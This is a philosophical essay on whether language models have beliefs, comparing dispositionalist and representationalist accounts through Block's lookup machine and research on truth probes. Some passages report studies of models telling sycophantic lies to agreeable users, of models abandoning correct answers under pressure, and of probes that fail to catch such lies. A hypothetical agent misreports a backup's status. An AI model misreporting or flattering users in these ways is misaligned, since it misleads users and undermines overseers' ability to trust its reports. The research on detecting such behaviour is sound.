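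He includes experience because we care about it. If a friend praised your cooking while silently thinking it was awful, you would want a description of her beliefs to reflect the silent thought. The example is not decisive, because the silent thought has effects that a narrow dispositionalist can count. For instance, your friend will be disposed to conclude that she should eat before her next visit, and this is a disposition to enter another mental state, whether or not that state feels like anything.

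Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue more generally that dispositions to infer and to form intentions already answer the objections that defeated behaviorism, so those objections give no reason to require feelings as well. They compare the case of someone who wants to do her duty and does it without any pleasure. The parallel is imperfect, because if Joe weren't surprised to find the fridge empty, that would count against his believing there was beer in it. But surprise also involves behavior that doesn't depend on feeling. A surprised person stops, looks again and revises his plans. A model that finds "Lyon, capital of France" in a report, flags it and checks another source has done something similar.

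In his argument about "schmelief", Schwitzgebel says that we need one word for what Trina and Jordan share despite their different architectures. This argument also seems to support the narrow view. Suppose that Trina is conscious and a robot is not, but both would tell you where the pills are and go to fetch them. We would also want a word for what they share, and we could apply it without first solving the problem of consciousness. Schwitzgebel can reply that we care about architecture only for what it supports, but about experience for its own sake. That difference is real, but it may only show that we need a separate word for experience.

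Schwitzgebel expects ordinary speakers to end up attributing beliefs to machines literally. He imagines a robot nursing assistant whose patient keeps pills in the second drawer. Someone moves the pills while the robot is out. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anybody has moved them and starts to search. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will at first mean belief*, a looser sense of "belief", but that the looser use will eventually become the literal meaning because speech doesn't mark the difference. Asking whether the robot *really* believes will then sound like a philosopher's quibble, and anyone who wants to talk about its consciousness will need other words.

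There are signs of such a shift, and of resistance to it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a striking increase in the public's readiness to attribute mental states to AI systems. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts a talk about language models making medical decisions, in which a listener interrupted to ask why the speaker had to use the word "beliefs". The speaker answered that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either.

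If the prediction comes true, it will become correct to say that the robot believes, but the robot will not have changed. One risk is that listeners will still associate the word with feelings and infer from "it believes the pills are there" that the robot is pleased to find them.

### What has the belief?

Chalmers uses a device similar to the asterisk in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to models, leaving open whether these are genuine beliefs, and asks what has them. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Perhaps they must, but in the meantime we can ask which thing has the relevant dispositions.

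In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarize Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the two most obvious candidates, the model and the hardware. The model doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies widely from one conversation to another. As for the hardware, a company may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. That leaves the instance, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance because it doesn't depend on any particular hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the last. Threads differ from instances when a company switches models partway through a conversation.

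Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models mid-conversation replaces one mind with another. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for use in later steps. Researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", it had already selected "rabbit" before it began the line. A new model would get the words written so far but not the stored plan, so it might choose a different rhyme. For a dispositionalist, this difference in behavior matters more than the difference in what is stored. If the user has mentioned that her daughter is allergic to nuts, both models can read this in the transcript and leave nuts out of a recipe. So a belief* about the allergy can survive the switch, though the intention to write "rabbit" probably doesn't.

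Characters complicate things further. Suppose a novelist is writing about a France whose capital is Lyon, and asks a chatbot to play the president's secretary. The secretary books a hotel in Lyon for a visiting minister and corrects a colleague who says that the government is in Paris. The novelist then steps out of the story and asks where to apply for a real permit at the culture ministry, and the chatbot directs her to Paris. What we say about the belief* that Paris is the capital depends on which candidate we ask about:

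| Candidate | Relevant behavior | Does it believe* that Paris is the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Give "Paris" in nearly every conversation outside fiction | Yes, if weights can have beliefs* at all |
| This instance | Writes "Lyon" in the story and relies on Paris outside it | Yes, and the request for a story excuses the exceptions |
| The secretary | Says Lyon, plans on Lyon and corrects people who say Paris | No, the secretary believes* that it is Lyon |

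Some philosophers would leave the secretary out of the table because she doesn't exist. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends characters because crediting them with beliefs and desires lets us explain and predict a conversation efficiently. A dispositionalist can agree that there is a pattern here, but it is fragile. If the novelist changed one sentence of the instructions, the secretary would start planning on Paris without any new evidence about where the government is.

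Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such shallow roles from personas, which are stable sets of values and dispositions that affect how a model behaves in many unrelated situations. They cite a finding that a helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model induced more deeply to be Voldemort doesn't. Several people wrote to Chalmers about a conscious being they thought they had met through long conversations with a chatbot. He calls it Aura, and it seems to be another persona. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to behave like Aura, and edited only the stored traces of that persona. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it.

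They think that a persona within a single conversation might be a mind, or that Aura might be one mind that appears in many conversations with the same model. They acknowledge that the second suggestion is awkward, because one mind may believe both P and not-P if two users tell Aura contradictory things about recent news. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. But for predicting what Aura will say next, it is more useful to ask what users have told her in each conversation.

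A milder change of personality can also matter. Sokol and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly and then pressed it about the Moon landing. It eventually withdrew its claim that the landing happened and, when forced to give a number, put the probability at 50 percent. The researchers took this as evidence that the model's usual firmness doesn't reflect a stable view of the world. This was only one conversation, and further pressure later shifted GPT-5.2's position even without the instruction. Still, the result suggests that "GPT-5.2 believes* that people landed on the Moon" is a generalization with exceptions, and that the model's instructions help determine when they occur.

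### One proposition at a time

For most purposes, the instance is the most useful candidate, since it is what a user relies on. An ordinary instance of one of the stronger 2026 models very probably believes* that Paris is the capital of France. The Madrid experiments show that sustained argument might persuade it to stop saying so, but few human beliefs have been tested by twenty turns of hostile philosophical argument. An instance that has just agreed, for the sake of friendship, that Barcelona is Spain's capital, but would still send a letter for the parliament to Madrid, is somewhere between believing* and not believing* that Madrid is the capital. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not believe* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, and a newer model does only if it uses the fact as well as working it out when asked.

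Consciousness also matters more for some beliefs than for others. Few of the dispositions that go with believing that Paris is the capital of France are feelings, so an instance without experiences could still match most of that stereotype. But believing that plaid dungarees are hideous involves being revolted by them. An instance could call them hideous, advise against buying them and recommend them to someone who wants to drive away a suitor, and so meet all five conditions for belief*. If it felt no revulsion, though, it would be much further from believing that they are hideous than from believing that Paris is the capital.

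## Do dispositions explain behavior, or is an inner representation needed?

Critics think dispositionalists give empty explanations of behavior. They are reminded of the medical student in a Molière play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. Suppose a man takes his umbrella because he believes that it will rain. If his belief is only a disposition to act as if it will rain, then he takes the umbrella because he is disposed to do that sort of thing. A representationalist can give a more informative explanation, that a record of the forecast in the man's memory caused him to reach for the umbrella.

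Liberal dispositionalists face this objection as much as Ryle did. They avoid the circularity objection by using mental words freely, but adding dispositions to feel and infer doesn't make a belief a cause.

### What fragility explains

Ryle replied that a glass can break because it was brittle as well as because a stone hit it. Citing a disposition in this way can be informative. If a glass breaks when someone taps it and we learn that it was brittle, we can infer that the tap need not have been unusually hard. If we learn that the man believed it would rain, we can infer that he wasn't just returning the umbrella to his sister, and that he will probably bring in the washing too. The student's answer is empty because his examiners already knew that opium puts people to sleep and wanted to know why. A dispositionalist has no answer to the corresponding question of how hearing one forecast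 gave the man so many new dispositions at once.

Some explanations that use "because" don't mention causes. A waiter can't divide 23 glasses equally among three trays because 23 isn't divisible by 3, but that fact doesn't cause anything. Perhaps beliefs also explain actions without causing them, by showing what made the actions sensible. Davidson objected to this suggestion in 1963. Suppose a man believes that it will rain and also that his sister wants her umbrella back. Either belief would make it sensible to take the umbrella, yet he may take it only for his sister's sake. Davidson concluded that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action.

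A dispositionalist could ask what the man would have done if his sister had told him to keep the umbrella. If he would have left it at home, he wasn't taking it because of the rain. But this test can give the wrong answer, because her message might have made him think about the weather for the first time that morning, and then he would have taken the umbrella anyway. To say which belief he acted on, the dispositionalist seems to need some fact about what happened inside him.

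### Are the causal bases representations?

Dispositionalists can allow for such facts, because dispositions can have causal bases, such as the molecular structure of a fragile glass. The man's dispositions concerning the rain and those concerning his sister presumably each have a basis in his brain. If only the second basis was active when he picked up the umbrella, he took it for her.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that this reply leads to a dilemma. If the bases are neural, nobody has found a brain area or a kind of brain state that goes with believing a particular P. The bases of one belief would then be an enormous variety of states, and it would be hard to see how they could produce reliable behavior. If the bases are psychological, mental representations are the obvious candidates, and dispositionalists seem to disagree with representationalists only about words.

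The neural alternative is less troublesome than they suggest. A mover handles glass, porcelain and ice with care because all three are fragile, though for different reasons. It is enough that each material breaks reliably in its own way. The psychological alternative would be a bigger concession. If representations turn out to be the bases of human beliefs, representationalists will have been right about what makes people act, although the two theories will still disagree about Breana, the alien who behaves and feels like a believer without having the usual representations.

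Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that in science we should take beliefs to be whatever best explains the laws about belief. On their view, if inner representations explain those laws better than dispositions do, then beliefs are inner representations. Owens rejects this approach because he thinks everyday talk about the mind isn't meant to pick out internal states with particular causal roles.

### Lying for a dollar

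Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on psychological findings about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Their main example is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun.

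Later, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to 5. Those paid $1 to lie gave an average rating of 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for a comparison group that told no lie. If reward alone explained the ratings, the students paid $20 should have liked the tasks more than those paid $1.

Dissonance theorists explain the result by the students' need to justify themselves. Twenty dollars, a lot of money in 1959, gave the better-paid students an excuse for lying. The others had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were decent people. They relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the tasks had been fun, which meant they hadn't really lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are inner states that interact according to laws.

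They explain Geraldine's behavior similarly. They think she criticizes her friend over lunch because the subject of drugs activates two conflicting beliefs about her own son, and being harsh about someone else's child relieves the discomfort. In their view, Schwitzgebel describes a familiar pattern of behavior but can't explain it.

A dispositionalist can describe the experiment without mentioning representations. The students were disposed to call the tasks dull and to see themselves as honest. After they lied without a good excuse, they became disposed to call the tasks fun. They also said they were more willing to take part in a similar experiment, which a dispositionalist would want to know before deciding that their beliefs had changed. This pattern is a law about how dispositions change, much like the law that some steels become brittle in the cold. Metallurgists explain that change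 by the steel's structure without treating brittleness as a separate item inside it.

Other psychologists have questioned the dissonance explanation. Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by noticing what they do. A student who praised the tasks for a dollar concludes that he must have enjoyed them, while one who received $20 concludes that he praised them for the money. Ryle would have liked this explanation, but there is evidence that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict, which Bem's account doesn't predict. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported on a related experiment in 39 laboratories. Dissonance theory predicts that students who freely agreed to write an essay against their own opinion would change their minds more than students who had little choice, but they didn't. The law that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum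 rely on most may therefore be less well supported than they assumed.

Another of their examples is the "sleeper effect", in which someone who rejected a claim because of its source finds it more convincing as she forgets the source. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger if nobody exercises it. But a disposition can grow stronger without being exercised, as when a rubber band left in a drawer becomes more brittle.

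Evidence about the form of thought is harder for dispositionalists to answer. People asked to sort cards into a pile of "spades and clubs" are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked for a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", even though the two piles contain the same cards. Saying that the second group is disposed to sort slowly only restates the result. A better explanation is that the second group is using an instruction that contains "non" twice, and has to work out whether each card fits it.

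A liberal dispositionalist, who counts silent speech among the relevant dispositions, might suggest that they repeat the instruction to themselves. This explanation is less plausible for another result. After people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", showing them a 3 too briefly for them to notice makes them quicker to respond to an 8, but showing them an 8 doesn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. They seem to respond to the form of the sentence without being aware of doing so. This is good evidence that people process sentence-like representations, but it is less clear that believing something consists in having one.

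### Silent speech and mental pictures

Schlosser objects that behaviorists can't account for silent speech and mental images, since these aren't outward behavior. The same objection applies to newer theorists who reject representations and explain thinking by bodily interaction with the world. Some of them say that imagining a beach is re-enacting the experience of seeing one. Schlosser objects that if seeing a beach is a direct interaction with it, nobody can re-enact this when no beach is there. Saying that the re-enactment happens "in the mind" doesn't help, because these theorists would still have to explain what that means. A representationalist can say that the person activates a representation of a beach, but Schlosser sees no comparable answer for anyone who rejects representations.

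Liberal dispositionalists, who already count silent speech among the manifestations of belief, can also accept that a mental image of a beach represents a beach, as a photograph does. A spoken sentence also represents something, but nobody infers from this that the speaker's belief is a stored sentence. Schlosser's argument is about what happens while people are thinking, so it doesn't show what the sleeper's belief about Rome consists in when he has no sentence or image in mind.

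### Which representation sent Cynthia to the fridge?

In the chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists have explanatory problems of their own. He targets what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. According to *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from the chapter, this view makes four claims. Someone who believes P normally has a representation of P in her mind. The representation is either there or not, with few cases in between. People act because their beliefs and desires interact causally in virtue of their contents. And each action comes from a specific set of representations, not from others with similar contents.

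Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She may have acted on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, or that there is some cheap beer where her roommate usually puts it. If the industrial-strength view is correct, there must be a fact about which of these representations caused her to get up. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification, and he thinks it arises only because representationalists have the wrong picture of the mind. Suppose her roommate says she went because she thought there was beer in the fridge. It would be absurd to scan her brain and tell him that he was wrong, and that she went because she thought there was Lucky Lager in the door.

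A second problem is the number of beliefs people would have to store. Cynthia believes that she has fewer than 100 bottles of beer in the fridge. She also seems to believe that she has fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on forever, but she can't have a separate representation for each. The problem remains even without the endless numbers. Her beliefs about the beer might vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possibilities for each. That makes a billion closely related propositions. If she stored only 1 percent of them, she would have ten million representations about a few bottles of beer.

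Representationalists usually reply that people store a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest, which they call tacit beliefs. Cynthia might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. But being able to derive something quickly isn't enough to believe it. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so 112 isn't divisible by 3. Someone who knows the rule can work this out in a moment, but it would be odd to say she believed it before she did.

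It is also unclear how to find out which beliefs are core. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose comparing response times, but this works only if other things are equal. They admit that recalling an old password may take longer than working out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate the time Cynthia needs to derive "There is beer" from the time she needs to process the words.

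### Do representationalists have to answer?

Representationalists have a reasonable reply to the problem of causal specification. If Cynthia's only relevant record is about Lucky Lager, her roommate was right that she went because she thought there was beer in the fridge, but he could have been more exact. There may also be a fact about which record she used, even if nobody knows it. A shop's stock program can answer hundreds of questions about beer from one entry, and a programmer can find out which entry it read. Whether human memory works like this is for scientists to discover. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel says that cognitive science is too unsettled for anyone to commit to such a picture. The problem is therefore a good reason to be cautious about how beliefs cause actions, but it doesn't show that representations play no part.

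Representationalists need to explain tacit belief, because in their view most beliefs are tacit. They must explain why Cynthia already believes that she has fewer than 101 bottles, while a person who knows the digit rule for divisibility by 3 doesn't yet believe that 112 isn't divisible by 3. The natural explanation is that Cynthia already relies on the first proposition and would be surprised to find it false. That makes the difference between having a tacit belief and merely being able to acquire one a difference in dispositions. A representationalist who gives this explanation has accepted a dispositional account of most of what people believe and kept representations only for core beliefs.

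Dispositionalists don't have to count Cynthia's beliefs, because one set of dispositions can fit many descriptions, some more exact than others. But they leave others to explain how she gets to the fridge. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, drafted in 2000 and published in 2002, Schwitzgebel was content with this and presented his account as a supplement to representational approaches, which he thought would work as well or better in some contexts. His position fits the evidence better than either side's claim to have refuted the other. Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas reject both theories in *lack of attitude* (2026), a chapter in the same volume as Schwitzgebel's. They propose a model-based view, in which descriptions of people's beliefs are idealized but still essential for understanding them.

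### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems to show that what happens inside matters. Programmers write out every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, and the machine stores them all. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the reply that comes next. It does the same after each later message, matching everything typed so far. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

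Block attacked behaviorist accounts of intelligence, but his example raises the same difficulty about belief. The machine would say that Paris is the capital of France, leave Paris out of a tour that avoids the capital, and object to a map that puts the government in Lyon. It has these dispositions even if nobody ever switches it on. Traditional dispositionalists who count only speech must therefore say it believes Paris is the capital. They could also require nonverbal actions, but Block's programmers could add stored movements for a robot body.

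Representationalists can more easily explain why the machine has no beliefs. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" occurs many times in its memory, but the machine only matches strings of letters and never uses the sentence as a premise. This explanation requires representationalists to deny that storing a sentence is enough for belief. Most of them already do, because they require a representation to play the right causal role.

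A language model has to compute its replies, whereas Block's machine stores a separate reply for each possible series of messages. If a user could choose from only 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible series after twenty turns. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and no model has nearly enough weights to store a reply for each series. A model also uses the same weights in every conversation. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that gave the wrong temperature for baking cakes, its answers about oven software and bakery budgets changed too. To make the same changes in Block's machine, its programmers would have to find and rewrite every affected reply.

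Suppose engineers could run a language model on every possible hour-long conversation and store its replies in a table. The table would respond exactly as the model does. Schwitzgebel's five conditions for belief* concern only what a system writes, so the table would believe* whatever the model believes*. His full dispositional account also requires experiences, so neither the table nor the model would fully believe anything without them.

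A dispositionalist who wants to attribute beliefs to the model but not to the table could require that a believer's dispositions share a causal basis, so that one change to that basis can alter many responses. This wouldn't require a stored sentence for each belief, and it would fit how a glance into an empty fridge changes many of a person's dispositions. But it would make belief depend partly on the believer's internal structure. If Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, turned out to contain an enormous table, the dispositionalist would have to say that he never believed his clients' returns were due on April 15.

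She could instead accept that the table believes, but point out that such a table is impossible in practice. Any real system that talks sensibly about almost anything must then be producing many of its replies from shared resources. This helps a dispositionalist find out what a model believes, because the same weights produce all its answers, so a few of them can be evidence about answers it hasn't given. The answers of Block's machine would be such evidence only if we trusted its programmers to have been consistent.

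## Do truth representations found inside a model undermine dispositionalism?

A language model, unlike Block's machine, computes each reply, and researchers can record every number in the computation. In many models, some of these numbers differ systematically between true and false statements. A representationalist may take this difference to be how a model marks a statement as true, and conclude that belief consists in such internal representations rather than in dispositions.

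Developers also have a practical reason to look inside a model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training based only on feedback about a system's behavior cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. It might learn to report its best guess, or to give whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. The two resulting systems answer alike as long as the developers judge correctly. They would answer differently if the developers were mistaken, so they have different dispositions, but mistaken developers couldn't tell from the answers which system they had.

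### How a truth probe is built

A truth probe is a small program, separate from the model, that takes in some of the model's internal numbers and classifies the statement the model is reading as true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built theirs in four steps:

1. They collected 1,594 labeled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Half were true.
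2. They gave each statement to a model and recorded its activations. A model processes text in stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every fragment of the text. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. They used the list for the final period, because by then the model has taken in the whole sentence.
3. They used 1,116 of the statements to find a weight for each number, such that the weighted sum tended to be high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights are the "truth direction" for that layer.
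4. They tested the probe on the other 478 statements, and then on statements of different kinds.

The probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the list of activations, after subtracting the average for the training statements, and w·h is the weighted sum. Suppose each list had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1. A statement with the values 1.5 and 0.5 would have a weighted sum of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. A statement with the values −1 and 0.4 would have a weighted sum of −2.4 and a probability of 0.08.

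Researchers usually score a probe by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe receives only the model's activations, not the statement itself, so a high score shows that the activations contain information related to truth, but not that the model uses this information.

### Early probes and negation

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labels by requiring the probe to treat a statement and its negation consistently. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labeled statements and reported high accuracy. That year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also tested whether altering activations along a truth direction changed the model's judgments.

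The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements included no negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The method of Burns and colleagues also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded statements with negations.

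The problem extends beyond negation. Researchers can train probes only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe might instead detect whether a statement is easy to verify online, or whether most people in the West accept it. Such a probe would pass the same tests as a truth probe but fail on the disputed questions that people most want to ask.

### Four standards

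Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a representation inside a model. The better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together logically and don't change with rewording. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
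- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way appropriate for a belief, to determine what to output.

They illustrate use with someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to resemble those for a false statement. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on the representation.

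The standard of use is therefore dispositional, since it concerns what the model would output if the representation were different. It also brings back the problem of holism. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two would output very different things. To decide whether a model is using a representation as a belief, we need some idea of what else it represents and what it is trying to do.

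Editing a model's activations matters because it shows that the representation affects what the model recommends in ordinary cases, such as when someone asks about the rain. A dispositionalist might object that the edit is an odd trigger for a disposition, since ordinary triggers are things like rain and questions, but that doesn't change what the edit shows about ordinary cases.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that every believer needs such a representation. They look inside models because they think behavior provides too little evidence of belief when a model has no body, makes no long-term plans and can't be paid for accurate forecasts. This reason is weaker now that agents carry out long software tasks. They also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would find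 them hard to read.

### Do newer probes generalize?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently across a statement and its negation, so negation is less of a problem than it was. It also finds that probes trained on simple statements work on answers to questions.

Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe handles negation depends on the layer. Their probe for plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it got negated statements almost exactly backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

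Other changes to the task or prompt still caused problems. One task was to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information. But a probe trained on the same task with only two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also turned the truth direction nearly at right angles to the original. The study's four models were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

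In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction (e.g. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

Nearly all of the same probes failed to detect lies told to please a user. To collect such lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and favored a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these cases. The training that turns a model into a chatbot may partly explain this failure, since similar probes scored 0.74 on the version without it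 and 0.62 on the chatbot.

A single probe trained on all the material, including the lies, did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that work across subjects and others that work for only one or a few. But they found the general direction only by including examples of the lies they wanted to detect, and a developer worried about a new kind of lie has no examples of it.

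### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But the moves determine the board, so even if the activations merely recorded the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board. To rule this out, researchers have to alter the supposed representation of a square and see whether the model's next moves change accordingly.

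Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, ran a test of this kind on beliefs. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They collected wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately about the person it had named. When they let the three models they tested continue writing after such answers, the models took back at most about a quarter of their mistakes.

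The researchers trained probes on 2,400 right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions. The probes were poor at identifying whether the models' own answers were correct, but much better at predicting whether a model would take an answer back. So they seem to have detected what the model was treating as true at that moment, which could differ from what it would say in another conversation.

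Next, Yang and Jia altered the activations at the last fragment of the answer. Moving them toward "false" made the models take back their answers more than 70 percent of the time, including many that were correct. Moving them toward "true" reduced retractions almost to zero. The intervention also changed what the models wrote after an answer. On one set of questions, the Llama model stopped right after its answer 74 percent of the time without intervention. After a push toward "false", it almost never stopped there and tended to add details, such as a birthplace, that could expose a mistake. One internal change therefore altered several dispositions that go with doubting an answer.

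Ying and colleagues got weaker results. They altered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one. Directions that worked for a single subject raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. In this experiment, the direction that best met the uniformity standard did badly on the use standard. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of narrower ones and that only the narrower ones influence the model's answers.

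### When the probe and the answer disagree

Suppose a user asks a software agent whether a backup has finished. The agent writes that it hasn't, but a well-tested probe classifies "the backup has finished" as true.

A representationalist who trusts the probe can say the agent believes the backup has finished, and that its answer was a lie or a slip. One who also thinks, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do, that people can store contradictory records may say the agent believes both that the backup has finished and that it hasn't.

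A dispositionalist will look at what else the agent does. If it deletes the original files and tells another agent that the disk is free, she will agree that it believes the backup is finished, because it is relying on that. If it waits, checks the progress again and warns the user not to unplug the drive, she will say that it believes what it wrote, whatever the probe shows. If it deletes the files but still warns the user about the drive, it is in between believing that the backup is finished and not believing it.

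The two theories disagree less than it may seem. Most representationalists require a representation to play the right causal role, so they too would hesitate to attribute the belief if the agent waited and kept checking. The theories disagree most clearly about the mixed case, where a representationalist may credit the agent with a belief that only some of its processes can use, while a dispositionalist will just describe the agent's mix of dispositions.

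*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a case in which a model's answers disagreed with a probe of its internal states. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others had been changed in one way so that it didn't. The model answered yes every time, but the probe scored 0.96 on argument structures it hadn't been trained on.

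Most of what the probe found was already in the model's output probabilities, although its answers make it look as if it knew which conclusions were invalid and never revealed it. The program in this experiment always picked the likelier word instead of sampling, and "yes" always scored higher than "no" as the next word, so the model answered yes every time. But the gap between the two scores was usually larger when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the conclusions by this gap alone scored 0.89.

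For example, suppose m is 4 for one conclusion and 2 for another. A program that always picks the likelier word will answer yes to both. A program that samples between the two words will answer no about 2 percent of the time for the first conclusion and 12 percent for the second. These are different dispositions, though the first program hides the difference. When the researchers counted an answer as yes only if m was above roughly 2.9, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent.

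Villuri and colleagues matched the new threshold's accuracy by putting four worked examples in the prompt, which left the weights unchanged. This helps answer the fair objection that the threshold is an extra part and so doesn't show what the model was already disposed to do. The examples largely preserved the ranking of the conclusions, so they seem to have removed a bias toward "yes" more than they taught the model logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90 percent.

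For a dispositionalist, the model without examples is a mixed case. It will accept an invalid conclusion when asked about it, but it is also disposed to reject many of the same conclusions after seeing a few worked examples. Its bias toward saying yes is a reasonable excuse for accepting them, because a model that says yes to everything gives no evidence of what it believes about any particular conclusion. But the excuse only removes evidence against the model believing that a conclusion is invalid, and the evidence that it does believe this comes from its rejections after it sees the examples.

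Some of what the probe detected also had little to do with logic. A probe scored 0.82 even when the model had not received the premises, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the score was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. So the activations contained some information about whether a conclusion followed from the premises.

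Probes added less in larger models. For the version with 8 billion weights, the probe's score was only 0.008 higher than the score from m. The version with 4 billion weights made 82 mistakes, and a probe gave the right verdict on 63 percent of them. The few cases the probe got right are the best candidates for knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. A dispositionalist would want to know whether the model would express it if asked other questions or given more time to reason.

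### A representation that affects nothing

Suppose that a probe reliably detects P in a model's activations, but that this representation would never affect what the model writes or does, whatever the question, task or conversation. A dispositionalist will say that the representation gives the model no belief that P. Most representationalists will agree, since even Fodor, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, required representations to have causal powers. Only someone who thinks that containing information is enough for belief would disagree, and they would have to explain why a tree with ninety rings doesn't believe that it is ninety years old.

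A liberal dispositionalist would make an exception if the representation made the model feel a silent conviction that P. The model would then have one of the dispositions that count toward believing P, and would resemble Strawson's weather watchers. But nobody knows how to tell whether a model feels anything.

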